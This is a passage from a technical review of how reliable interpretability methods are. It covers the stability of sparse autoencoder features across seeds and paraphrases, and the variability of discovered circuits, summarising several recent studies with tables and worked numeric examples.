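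Ensembles gain some of their stability simply by pooling SAEs, without making any single SAE more reliable. A feature with a 30% chance of reappearing in any one SAE has a 94% chance of reappearing in at least one of eight. Pooling can also produce duplicate features, which can cause problems. Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender information from a classifier of professions by deleting the 20 features most related to gender. The averaged ensemble did worse than a single large SAE for all four pairs of professions, perhaps because it had more than 20 such features and some were left in place. Boosting, in which each new SAE learns what the earlier ones left unexplained, did better than the single SAE on this test, but its SAEs cannot be trained in parallel.

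Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features and avoided most duplicates by merging those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They then started a new SAE from the 16,384 features most likely to reappear and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. An SAE started from the features least likely to reappear did worse than one started from random weights and given the same short training.

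But low-stability directions can still help reconstruction. During the brief training, some of the pooled features moved towards directions that were less likely to reappear. Raising the number of active features in ordinary TopK SAEs from 32 to 80 also increased the explained variance from 86% to 90% and the unstable share from 5% to 12%. An SAE that contains only the most reproducible features may therefore leave out something real.

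### When runs agree because they start alike

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) challenges the result for anchored SAEs. Anchoring groups activations into clusters and uses the cluster centres as the initial feature directions. Every run had the same centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung therefore gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same shared initialisation. In the table, distance is 1 minus the mean cosine of matched features, so a lower distance means greater stability. R² measures reconstruction.

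| Training method | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 R² | Pythia-160M distance | Pythia-160M R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Anchored SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start alone gave more stability than the full method. When anchored SAEs on Pythia began from different random dictionaries, the distance between them fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. These tests used default settings, one class of images and one layer of a small language model, so anchoring might help elsewhere.

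Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training. If the runs start far apart and move closer, something in the data or the training objective is drawing them to the same features, but agreement between runs that start close and stay close is no evidence of this. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) has a similar problem. It trains SAEs in parallel and pushes them to agree, so their similarity is not independent confirmation.

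### Truer features or a stronger preference?

Runs with independent starts can also agree because the training objective favours one solution among several that fit equally well. In the previous section's example of music and jazz, an L1 penalty would lead every run to the same wrong direction for jazz. Higher stability therefore does not by itself show that the features are closer to those the model uses.

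Tests with known features give some reason for optimism, because agreement between runs fell along with accuracy. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 features on data made from 800, the learned features matched the true ones with a mean cosine of 0.75 and matched each other across runs with a mean of 0.60. Both figures were higher when the dictionary was large enough. But these runs started independently, with nothing added to make them agree. A shared start would raise agreement without necessarily making the features more accurate.

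Fel and colleagues have more direct evidence for anchoring. In collages of known objects, the anchored SAEs' best single feature for each object detected it with about 95% accuracy, compared with 81% to 83% for TopK SAEs. But the anchored SAEs also started at cluster centres, which an ordinary SAE could do too, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the starting point from that of the constraint.

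A built-in preference is more convincing if it also improves results it does not directly control. *Aligned Training* fixes the product of each feature's encoder weights and decoder direction at 1, so that a feature responds in proportion to its own direction. This made SAEs more similar across seeds, nearly eliminated dead features and improved reconstruction, without extra training compute. On a test of removing misleading cues, it helped consistently on Pythia-160M but was slightly worse than ordinary training on Gemma-2-2B when few features were active.

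Benchmark scores are weak evidence that features are true. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites experiments in which random features did as well as trained SAEs on three common tests, including automatic explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could also get high explanation scores, but few of their features were stable. Methods for raising stability could be tested on a random network too. If the gain is just as large there, it probably comes from the method's built-in preference and not from anything the model has learned.

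## Do active features survive a small change of wording?

An auditor who uses an SAE usually reads the list of features that are active on a prompt. Retraining the SAE with another seed can change that list, but so can rewording the prompt with the same model and SAE. After an ordinary paraphrase, strongly active features nearly always stay on the list, while weakly active ones often drop off. Much more of the list can change when researchers search for the worst-case change of wording, although some of this may correctly reflect a change in the model's activations.

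### Small shifts near a cutoff

Suppose a TopK SAE keeps three features (k = 3), and a rewording slightly changes the scores of two features near the cutoff:

| Feature | Score on the original prompt | Score on the reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| B | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| C | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The active features change from A, B and C to A, B and D, which gives a Jaccard index of 2/4, or 0.5. The scores of C and D change by only 0.02, but their activations change by 1.02, 51 times as much. If the two scores were 0.002 apart, the factor would be about 500. The factor grows without limit as the gap shrinks, so this step has no finite condition number.

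A JumpReLU SAE has the same kind of jump at each feature's threshold. With a threshold of 1, a score of 1.01 gives an activation of 1.01, but a score of 0.99 gives 0. In the standard design, the cutoff is at zero, so features fade out gradually. When a feature's score falls from 0.01 to −0.01, its activation barely changes, but the feature still drops off the list of active features. This lowers the Jaccard index as much as losing the strongest feature would.

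Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how much a feature's distance from the cutoff affects whether it survives a paraphrase. They trained a TopK SAE, which keeps 128 of 12,288 features, on GPT-2 and had GPT-4o paraphrase 150 texts. They sorted the features selected on the original texts into eight equal groups by distance above the cutoff. In the closest group, 94.1% dropped out after the paraphrase, compared with 44.7% in the fifth group and 0.6% in the farthest. Across all eight groups, about half dropped out. These rates may not hold for single tokens, because they trained the SAE on single tokens but applied it to activations averaged over each text.

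In one example, a sentence described the band BIGBANG as a musical entity that "transcends language", and a feature ranked 128th, just 0.022 above the cutoff. The paraphrase called BIGBANG a musical group that "surpasses language barriers", and the feature fell to 155th.

Allowing more active features made the problem worse. When Huang and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the survival rate of the less common features fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. The share of texts with a gap of less than 0.01 at the cutoff rose from 10% to 54%. They also tried a training penalty that keeps a feature ranked above its closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, this raised the survival rate from 46.7% to 55.5% in GPT-2, but there was no gain in a similar test on Gemma-2-9B.

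### Searching for the worst case

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) looked for the largest change in features that a rewording might cause. They used published SAEs for small models from five families: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They also tested transcoders for all of these except the Qwen model. An SAE reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder has the same structure but predicts a feedforward layer's output from that layer's input. A transcoder therefore approximates the layer's calculation, and researchers use transcoders to trace circuits.

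In each Wikipedia sentence, Ladner and Althoff chose a target word with many meanings and changed only the words before it, because later words cannot affect its activation. A minor change replaced one word with a synonym from the dictionary WordNet. A medium change replaced all the content words before the target. For a major change, a language model rephrased the sentence. The table gives the Jaccard index between the 20 most active features before and after the minor and major changes.

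| Model | Method | One synonym, worst layer | One synonym, average of layers | Full rephrasing, worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
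| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Two lists of 20 features share about 2 features at a Jaccard index of 0.05, 8 or 9 at 0.27, and 16 or 17 at 0.70. The transcoder was much more stable than the SAE on GPT-2 but less stable on Gemma 2, so neither method is more stable in general.

These figures describe the worst case over a range of activations, including ones that no paraphrase produced. For each entry of the activation, Ladner and Althoff recorded the lowest and highest value that any paraphrase produced, then searched the whole box defined by these ranges for the activation that changed the top 20 most. If two paraphrases gave the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also contain (0, 1) and (1, 0), which neither produced. GPT-2's activations have 768 entries, so nearly all of the box may correspond to no real sentence. On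 layer 6, about 74 features were active on the average original sentence, but 8,433 could be active somewhere in its box.

The same caution applies to the paper's main example, a request for instructions on how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. The minor change replaces "someone" with "somebody". The search found an activation in the box where all four biology-related features dropped out of the top eight, so an auditor might not notice that the request was about growing a biological sample. But this activation came from the search, not from the sentence with "somebody".

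Real paraphrases seem to change the list less. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) compared 300 English sentences with paraphrases that native speakers had checked, using Gemma-3-27B and SAEs with 10 to 20 active features. The average Jaccard index was 0.63, so two lists of 15 features would share 11 or 12. The model is much larger than those in the table, which may explain part of the difference.

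### What the certified bounds guarantee

A search can miss an even worse activation, so Ladner and Althoff also calculated how many features are certain to stay in the top 20 everywhere in the box. Each feature's lowest and highest scores in the box are easy to calculate exactly because the encoder is linear up to that point. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest score.

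The following example uses a top two instead of a top 20:

| Feature | Score on the original | Range in the box |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 to 10 |
| B | 6 | 5 to 7 |
| C | 5 | 4 to 6 |

No other feature can reach A's lowest score of 8, so A must stay in the top two. Both A and C can reach B's lowest score of 5, so B might drop out. The method therefore guarantees one of the two features, which means a Jaccard index of at least 1/3. This guarantee is cautious because the method treats each range separately. If B and C always rise and fall together, C never overtakes B, but the method still doesn't guarantee that B stays.

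Even after retraining the SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2 to be more robust, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee survival under every paraphrase for only 2 or 3 of its top 20 features. This corresponds to a Jaccard index of at least 0.05 to 0.08 between the top 20 features before and after paraphrasing. The other 17 or 18 may also survive, but the calculation cannot prove it.

The retraining was more successful at improving reconstruction. Ordinary SAE training measures the reconstruction error at single activations, while verification-aware training calculates limits on the error over a whole box around each activation and penalizes large limits. This reduced the certified limit on the error in any entry of the activation by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell from 74 to 14, though reconstruction of the original sentences became slightly worse.

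The benefit depends on the size of the box. When Ladner and Althoff let every entry vary by 0.1, the median limit fell from 320 to 95, but it rose from 11 to 30 when they let every entry vary by 0.01. The retrained SAE has 14 active features on average, so its top 20 must often include inactive features, which makes the overlap harder to interpret.

### When the features should change

An SAE describes the model's activations, so if a new wording changes how the model processes the text, the active features should change too. Ladner and Althoff raise this objection themselves. GPT-2's most probable next token changed for 21% of the minor paraphrases, and they conclude that the overlap is low partly because the model is not very robust.

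We can't tell from the 21% how much of the change in features is faithful, because it comes from real paraphrases, while the overlap figures come from the search. The most probable token can also change just because two tokens were nearly tied, as happens with rounding errors, or stay the same while the activation changes a lot. SAEs also appear to add some instability of their own. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that deliberately chosen changes to a prompt could alter the SAE's features without notably affecting the model's own activations.

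Added context is a clearer case of a faithful change. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed 1,000 prompts in six ways and tested 27 SAEs on eight models. For example, they took a prompt about a woman called Maya who bought two concert tickets and put an unrelated sentence about an office window in front of it, added a comma, or changed "Maya" to "Olivia". They always measured the features at the same word of the original prompt. In all 27 SAEs, added context and formatting had a larger effect than small edits to words or punctuation, about three times as large on average.

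In the small model Pythia-70M, Mei and Ma then blocked attention to the added text, so that the model could not use it when processing the original words. This removed more than 90% of the effect, so most of the change in features came from information the model had taken from the added text. The changes were also systematic. Mei and Ma selected features that responded consistently to one set of variants, and these features moved in the same direction on about 95% of new variants. Averaging over more prompts with the same kind of added context would therefore not remove the effect.

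It is harder to tell which features should stay active when a description becomes more specific. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether a noun's features stay active when adjectives are added, as one might expect because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. They added up to five adjectives to 200 nouns. Typically 20% to 60% of the features that had been active on the noun became inactive, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. A TopK SAE limits the number of active features, so once it reaches that limit, each new feature must displace an old one. But Bolik and colleagues also found these losses in SAEs without a fixed limit.

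In the middle layers of a small Gemma 3 model, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer. Most of these had scores close to zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative scores. The model may therefore have used the information earlier, even though the feature was missing from the list at the layer under study. Some features may also be lost through absorption, in which a specific feature such as "algebra" becomes active and a general one such as "mathematics" does not. Absorption is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because Bolik and colleagues found similar losses in SAEs designed to reduce it.

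### How reliably does a feature respond?

Researchers usually name a feature after looking at texts that activate it, so they don't see similar texts that fail to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured feature sensitivity, the probability that a feature is active on text similar to its activating examples. For each feature, they collected 15 of its activating examples, mostly the strongest, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts. A feature active on seven of the ten would have a sensitivity of 0.7.

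Most features in a Gemma 2 SAE with a million features scored well on sensitivity, but 82 of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of these had 0.2 or less. The quality of the generated texts does not seem to explain these low scores. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples.

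Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. These averages are probably too high, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were very rare or that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 79% of features in the million-feature SAEs.

Tian and colleagues found slightly higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features, whereas Huang and colleagues found that the less common features became less reliable. One likely reason for the difference is that Tian and colleagues based their texts mostly on the strongest examples, where a feature is far above the cutoff, while Huang and colleagues also counted texts on which a feature was barely active. Huang and colleagues' test is more relevant to a monitor that must detect faint signs of deception.

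Even features that respond to the same content in two languages can fail to respond to it in a third. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content. These features were inactive on 7% to 15% of English paraphrases, depending on the layer. In the deepest layer tested, they were inactive on 26% of the same sentences in Serbian written in the Latin alphabet and 35% in Serbian Cyrillic, although the two versions differ only in alphabet. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

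## How much do discovered circuits change when the analysis is repeated?

Circuits often change considerably when researchers repeat the search on slightly different data or with other reasonable settings. In the main test of this kind, two circuits found from resampled versions of one dataset shared on average about 70% of their edges (the connections in a circuit). This is partly because researchers score every edge and keep only those above a cutoff, so a small change in the scores can change which edges stay. A cutoff also partly explains why lists of active SAE features change.

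### From a pair of prompts to a circuit

The search starts with pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted, that call for different answers. Three tasks recur in the studies below:

- **Subject-verb agreement.** The clean prompt might be "The book on the table", which needs a singular verb, and the corrupted one "The books on the table".
- **Indirect object identification.** After "Then, Jessica and Rachel went to the garden. Rachel gave a drink to", the model should answer "Jessica". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "Rachel" with a third name.
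- **Greater-Than.** The model completes a sentence about a war that lasted from the year 1317 to the year 13__, and should choose a number above 17. In the corrupted prompt, the war starts in 1301.

The researcher measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, for example by subtracting the probability of plural verbs from that of singular verbs. The researcher then looks for the edges that make this preference differ between the two prompts. An edge runs from the output of one component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

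Activation patching tests an edge directly by running the model on the clean prompt but replacing the edge's value with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the preference falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the edge scores 0.1. Many studies do the reverse and restore one clean value in a corrupted run, which can give a different result. For example, if two edges carry the same information and either is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one brings back the whole preference.

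Exact patching takes two runs of the model per edge and example, so 100 examples in GPT-2 small require about 6.5 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores for an example from two forward runs and one backward run. It multiplies the change in each edge's activation by the gradient of the preference. The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant throughout that change. A version called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does for parts of the input.

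For example, suppose the preference rises with an edge's activation until the activation reaches 1 and then stays level. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Method | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | not needed | 1 |
| EAP, with the gradient from the clean prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the gradients at the two ends | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| EAP-IG | 0.33 | 1 |

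EAP misses the edge completely because it takes the gradient at the clean value, where the preference is flat. EAP-IG gets the right answer here because it averages the gradient along the path between the clean and corrupted values, and that gradient is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest.

The researcher then averages each edge's scores over the dataset, keeps the edges with the largest averages, and removes any that no longer connect to the rest of the circuit.

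### How a cutoff turns small changes into a different circuit

Suppose a circuit is limited to 20 edges. The top 17 are always included, and the last three come from six other candidates. The table shows the six candidates' average scores on two datasets.

| Edge | First dataset | Second dataset | In the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.053 | 0.050 | both times |
| B | 0.051 | 0.047 | first only |
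| C | 0.050 | 0.048 | first only |
| D | 0.049 | 0.052 | second only |
| E | 0.048 | 0.051 | second only |
| F | 0.047 | 0.049 | neither time |

No score changes by more than 8%, but two of the 20 edges are replaced, which gives a Jaccard index of 18/22, or 0.82. If the circuit had only three edges and two were replaced, the index would be 1/5. A few edges with nearly equal scores can therefore make a small circuit look very unstable.

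Changes of 8% are realistic. Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching scores for every edge of GPT-2 small on two tasks, and found that the standard deviation of an edge's score across examples was often about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The variation in the exact scores is real, since an edge may matter more for some prompts than for others, but it limits how precisely a finite dataset can estimate the average score. With 100 examples, the standard error is about 5% of the mean for exact scores and at least 10% for EAP.

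If two edges have true averages of 0.050 and 0.048 and their errors are independent, a ranking based on 100 examples puts them in the wrong order 28% of the time with exact scores and 39% of the time when the standard deviation equals the mean. With 2,500 examples, the 39% falls to 7%. More data therefore helps unless the true averages are equal.

### Repeating the search 100 times

Méloux and colleagues applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap datasets, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The first three numeric columns below give the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. The last column shows how often the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model.

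| Model | Task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 8% |
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Llama | Agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 80% |
| Llama | Indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Llama | Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Llama Instruct | Agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 75% |
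| Llama Instruct | Indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Llama Instruct | Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Mean | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 | 44% |

The bootstrap mean of 0.561 is well below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. The mean would be about 0.50 without GPT-2's agreement circuit, which has a single edge and was the same every time.

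Some of the least stable circuits were also poor explanations. Llama's circuits for indirect objects disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of the prompts. In the Instruct version, the circuits for this task had only 3 to 12 edges, depending on the settings. Their instability is weak evidence of how stable a working circuit would be. The Greater-Than circuits are better evidence because they matched the full model on 79% of prompts and still had little overlap. GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects is also better evidence. Its index of 0.67 means that two circuits of 20 edges would share 16.

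New datasets gave more stable circuits than the bootstrap, which is surprising because two bootstrap samples should differ by about as much as two new samples of the same size from the same source. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise. But Llama's circuit error for indirect objects fell from 66% to about 15% on the new datasets, so these probably differed from the original in some other way, such as their size or the type of prompt. The means also cover different cases, since the agreement task had no paraphrases. On the five combinations with paraphrases, the mean was 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.80 for paraphrases.

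### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues tested how much the method's settings matter by analysing the same data with seven configurations, which varied the gradient approximation, the way of averaging over examples and the replacement values for patching. They compared each circuit with the median of the seven.

In Llama Instruct, two of these comparisons gave almost disjoint circuits. For indirect objects, the circuit from averaging the gradients at the two ends had nine edges and the median circuit had six, with only one in common (a Jaccard index of 0.071). For Greater-Than, a version of EAP-IG that took the median score over examples had an index of 0.086, with three edges shared between circuits of 10 and 28 edges. The circuits in each comparison had nearly the same error rate, so it is not a reason to prefer either one.

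A circuit that is perfectly stable under resampling can still depend on a setting of the method used to find it. For agreement in GPT-2, the usual version of EAP-IG found a single-edge circuit with an error of 6%. Another version, which interpolates between the activations instead of the inputs, found a circuit of 21 edges with an error of 5%, and it did not include that single edge.

Some edges recur when the analysis is repeated, but in the most extreme cases the circuits differ so much that two researchers studying one model and task "could easily reach completely different conclusions", as Méloux and colleagues write in a summary for general readers. When they varied many choices at once for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits. Seven edges appeared in more than 70% of the circuits, and one of these, from a late feedforward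 layer straight to the output, appeared in 92%. Reporting how often each edge appears would therefore be more informative than reporting a single circuit.

The strength of the corruption matters too, since each strength tests something slightly different. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the clean prompt instead of writing a second prompt, and tried nine noise levels between 0.01 and 5 in GPT-2 small. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at a noise level of about 0.2, so comparing only two circuits would be least informative there.

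### A better approximation

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces some of the variation to how EAP-IG calculates its scores. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient along a path by the total change in an edge's activation, so every step gets the same weight, even if the activation hardly moves during some steps and jumps during others. Wu and colleagues instead use conductance, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step and sums the results.

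In an example from their proof, the input moves from 0 to 3, and one edge's activation changes mostly in the middle of that range, where the activation has no effect on the output.

| Input | Change in activation | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

Conductance gives this edge a score of 0.67, which is exactly how much the output changes when the researcher patches it. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1.67 by the average gradient of 0.67 and gets 1.11. Suppose a second edge contributes 1 to the output at a steady rate. Both methods give it a score of 1, so EAP-IG wrongly ranks the first edge above the second.

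Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions. Edges in a real network also affect one another, so the proof does not show how well the method works there. They therefore tested it on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 examples from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits found with conductance overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG. Both methods' circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well, so conductance did not gain stability by choosing irrelevant edges.

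The improvement takes almost no extra computation, because both methods need gradients at the same steps. But it can only reduce the approximation error, not the variation between examples, which is present even in exact scores.

### Different templates, different circuits

Researchers usually generate prompts from templates, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]", and average the scores over all the prompts. Wu and colleagues found that this averaging can mix several mechanisms. They searched for a circuit in GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 agreement prompts from many templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in the other tasks they tested.

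Averaging over prompt templates that rely on different mechanisms can hide one of the mechanisms and make the result unstable. Suppose template A relies on three edges that each score 1.0, template B relies on three other edges that each score 0.9, and the researcher keeps three edges.

| Share of prompts from B | Average for A's edges | Average for B's edges | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | A's three edges |
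| 55% | 0.45 | 0.495 | B's three edges |

A slightly different mix of prompts gives a circuit that shares no edges with the original. If the researcher draws 100 prompts at random from a pool with equal numbers of each template, B's edges are selected about 31% of the time. Two such samples give completely different circuits about 43% of the time, even though the scores within each template never vary. Analysing the templates separately removes this source of instability and shows both mechanisms.

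This result may be compatible with the index of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. If each paraphrased dataset contains a similar mix of sentence structures, the averaged circuits can be similar even when the circuits for individual prompts differ. Paraphrases may also keep the structure that the model uses.

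Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. They illustrate the problem with two agreement prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The circuits for these prompts had 712 and 754 edges and shared about 164. On the second prompt, the full model scored the correct verb form 0.12 higher than the wrong one. With only that prompt's own circuit active, the difference was 0.07. With only the first prompt's circuit active, it was −0.22, meaning the wrong form scored higher.

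Wu and colleagues interpret this as the circuit acting against its purpose, but the circuit may simply have had no effect. Edges outside the circuit keep their values from the corrupted prompt, where the other verb form is correct, so a circuit with no effect would probably also leave the model preferring the wrong verb. The example still shows that a circuit can fail on another template, but a single chosen pair can't show how often this happens. Transfer in the opposite direction mostly worked, with a preference of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the full model.

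Training models with few non-zero weights, which tends to make circuits smaller, did not solve the problem. On a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, circuits from different templates had an average index of 0.31 to 0.34 in these sparse models and about 0.37 in ordinary ones. Among the sparse models, overlap between templates rose as the number of non-zero weights fell, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks. The models may have been reusing the same few components across tasks.

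### When the faithfulness ratio is ill-conditioned

Researchers often judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the full model's effect that it reproduces. The effect is the preference on the clean prompt minus the preference on the corrupted prompt:

faithfulness = effect with only the circuit active / effect in the full model

A value of 1 is perfect. The table shows two prompts on which the circuit's preference differs from the full model's by 0.02.

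| | Strong effect | Weak effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preference on the corrupted prompt | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Preference on the clean prompt, full model | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Preference on the clean prompt, circuit | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Effect in the full model | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Effect with the circuit | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| Faithfulness | 0.96 | −1 |
| Error | 4% | 200% |

The trouble comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which is ill-conditioned. On the weak prompt, a 1% error in the 0.61 changes the difference of 0.01 by 61%, while the same error changes the difference on the strong prompt by 1.2%.

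Wu and colleagues found extreme cases of this in GPT-2 small. For one agreement prompt, a 31-edge circuit had a relative error of 27%, but some larger circuits had errors of about 8,000%. Across prompts, the largest relative errors usually occurred where the full model's effect was close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller for these prompts, so the relative error overstated how badly the circuits had failed.

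The division is only part of the explanation. On prompts with a weak effect, importance was also spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size left out a larger share of it. Wu and colleagues regard the variation between prompts as largely benign, but the missing share is still a limitation for anyone who wants to explain the weak cases specifically.

The way researchers average faithfulness over a dataset can make the problem better or worse. In the table, the average of the two errors is 102%, but adding up the effects before dividing gives 0.47/0.51, an error of 8%. Wu and colleagues recommend this second calculation, which matches the way circuit searches average their scores. However, it allows errors in opposite directions to cancel. If the circuit's effect is 0.3 too large on one prompt and 0.3 too small on another, the result looks perfect. The average absolute gap would reveal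 these errors, and it doesn't require division.

### Circuits with a stability guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose keeping only the components that a search finds consistently. They delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. For image models, they used a deletion probability of 60% and included a component in the circuit if the evidence showed that the search selects it in more than 95% of such subsets. If the search leaves a component out in more than 95%, the method certifies it as outside the circuit. Otherwise the method abstains, and in practice the component is also left out.

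The guarantee follows from a simple argument. Suppose someone replaces one image in the dataset. In 60% of the subsets, the random deletion removes that image anyway, so the replacement can affect at most 40% of the searches. A component that the search selects more than 95% of the time must still win more than 55% of the time, which is a majority. With two replacements, both images disappear in only 36% of subsets, and the majority is no longer certain. The guarantee therefore covers one change. In general, with a deletion probability p and a threshold τ, it covers the largest whole number r for which

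pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit remains unchanged, but their proof shows only that the majority vote does not flip. A component whose share of the vote falls from 96% to 56% keeps its majority, but the method would now abstain and leave it out. The guarantee covers changes in the choice of examples, but not in the scoring method, corruption or template.

The main test used 100 object classes from ImageNet, with 50 images per class, and the image classifier ResNet-101. The components were the network's channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Anani and colleagues set all channels outside the circuit to zero and measured how often the network still recognized the class. They compared the best certified circuits with the best ordinary ones:

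| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Channels kept, ordinary | Channels kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| Unusual settings and poses (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| Photographs that fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |

The certified circuits were smaller and scored higher on accuracy than ordinary ones, and the channels they left out often responded to things that merely accompany the object, such as the wrist under a digital watch. But the accuracy figures should be read with caution, because the test for each class used only images of that class. A crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. This may be why a circuit can score 94% on images where the full model scores 7%. On another architecture, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, certified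 and ordinary circuits differed in accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

When Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds, the circuits had an average index of 0.97. The dataset was the same and only the random deletions differed, so this mainly shows that 1,000 subsets are enough.

They also applied the method to EAP-IG on GPT-2 small. The certified circuits matched the 100% accuracy of ordinary ones on all three language tasks, with 38% to 75% fewer edges. They still had roughly 300 to 4,200 edges, many more than the circuits of Méloux and colleagues, so the stability of the two sets is hard to compare.

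For these tasks, the guarantee covers between 8 and 59 changes to a dataset of 100 prompts. Reaching 59 requires deleting each prompt with a probability of 99%, which leaves one prompt on average and none in about 37% of subsets. The guarantee then depends heavily on how the software handles an empty dataset. With 1,000 images per class, the same deletion rate leaves about ten images, and the certified image circuits still did better than ordinary ones.

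The 1,000 searches on the image model took 2.4 times as long as a single search, because Anani and colleagues stored the scores for each image and averaged them again for every subset instead of rerunning the network. The same approach lets a bootstrap run with little extra compute for any method that averages scores over examples, including EAP-IG.

### Have attribution graphs had a comparable test?

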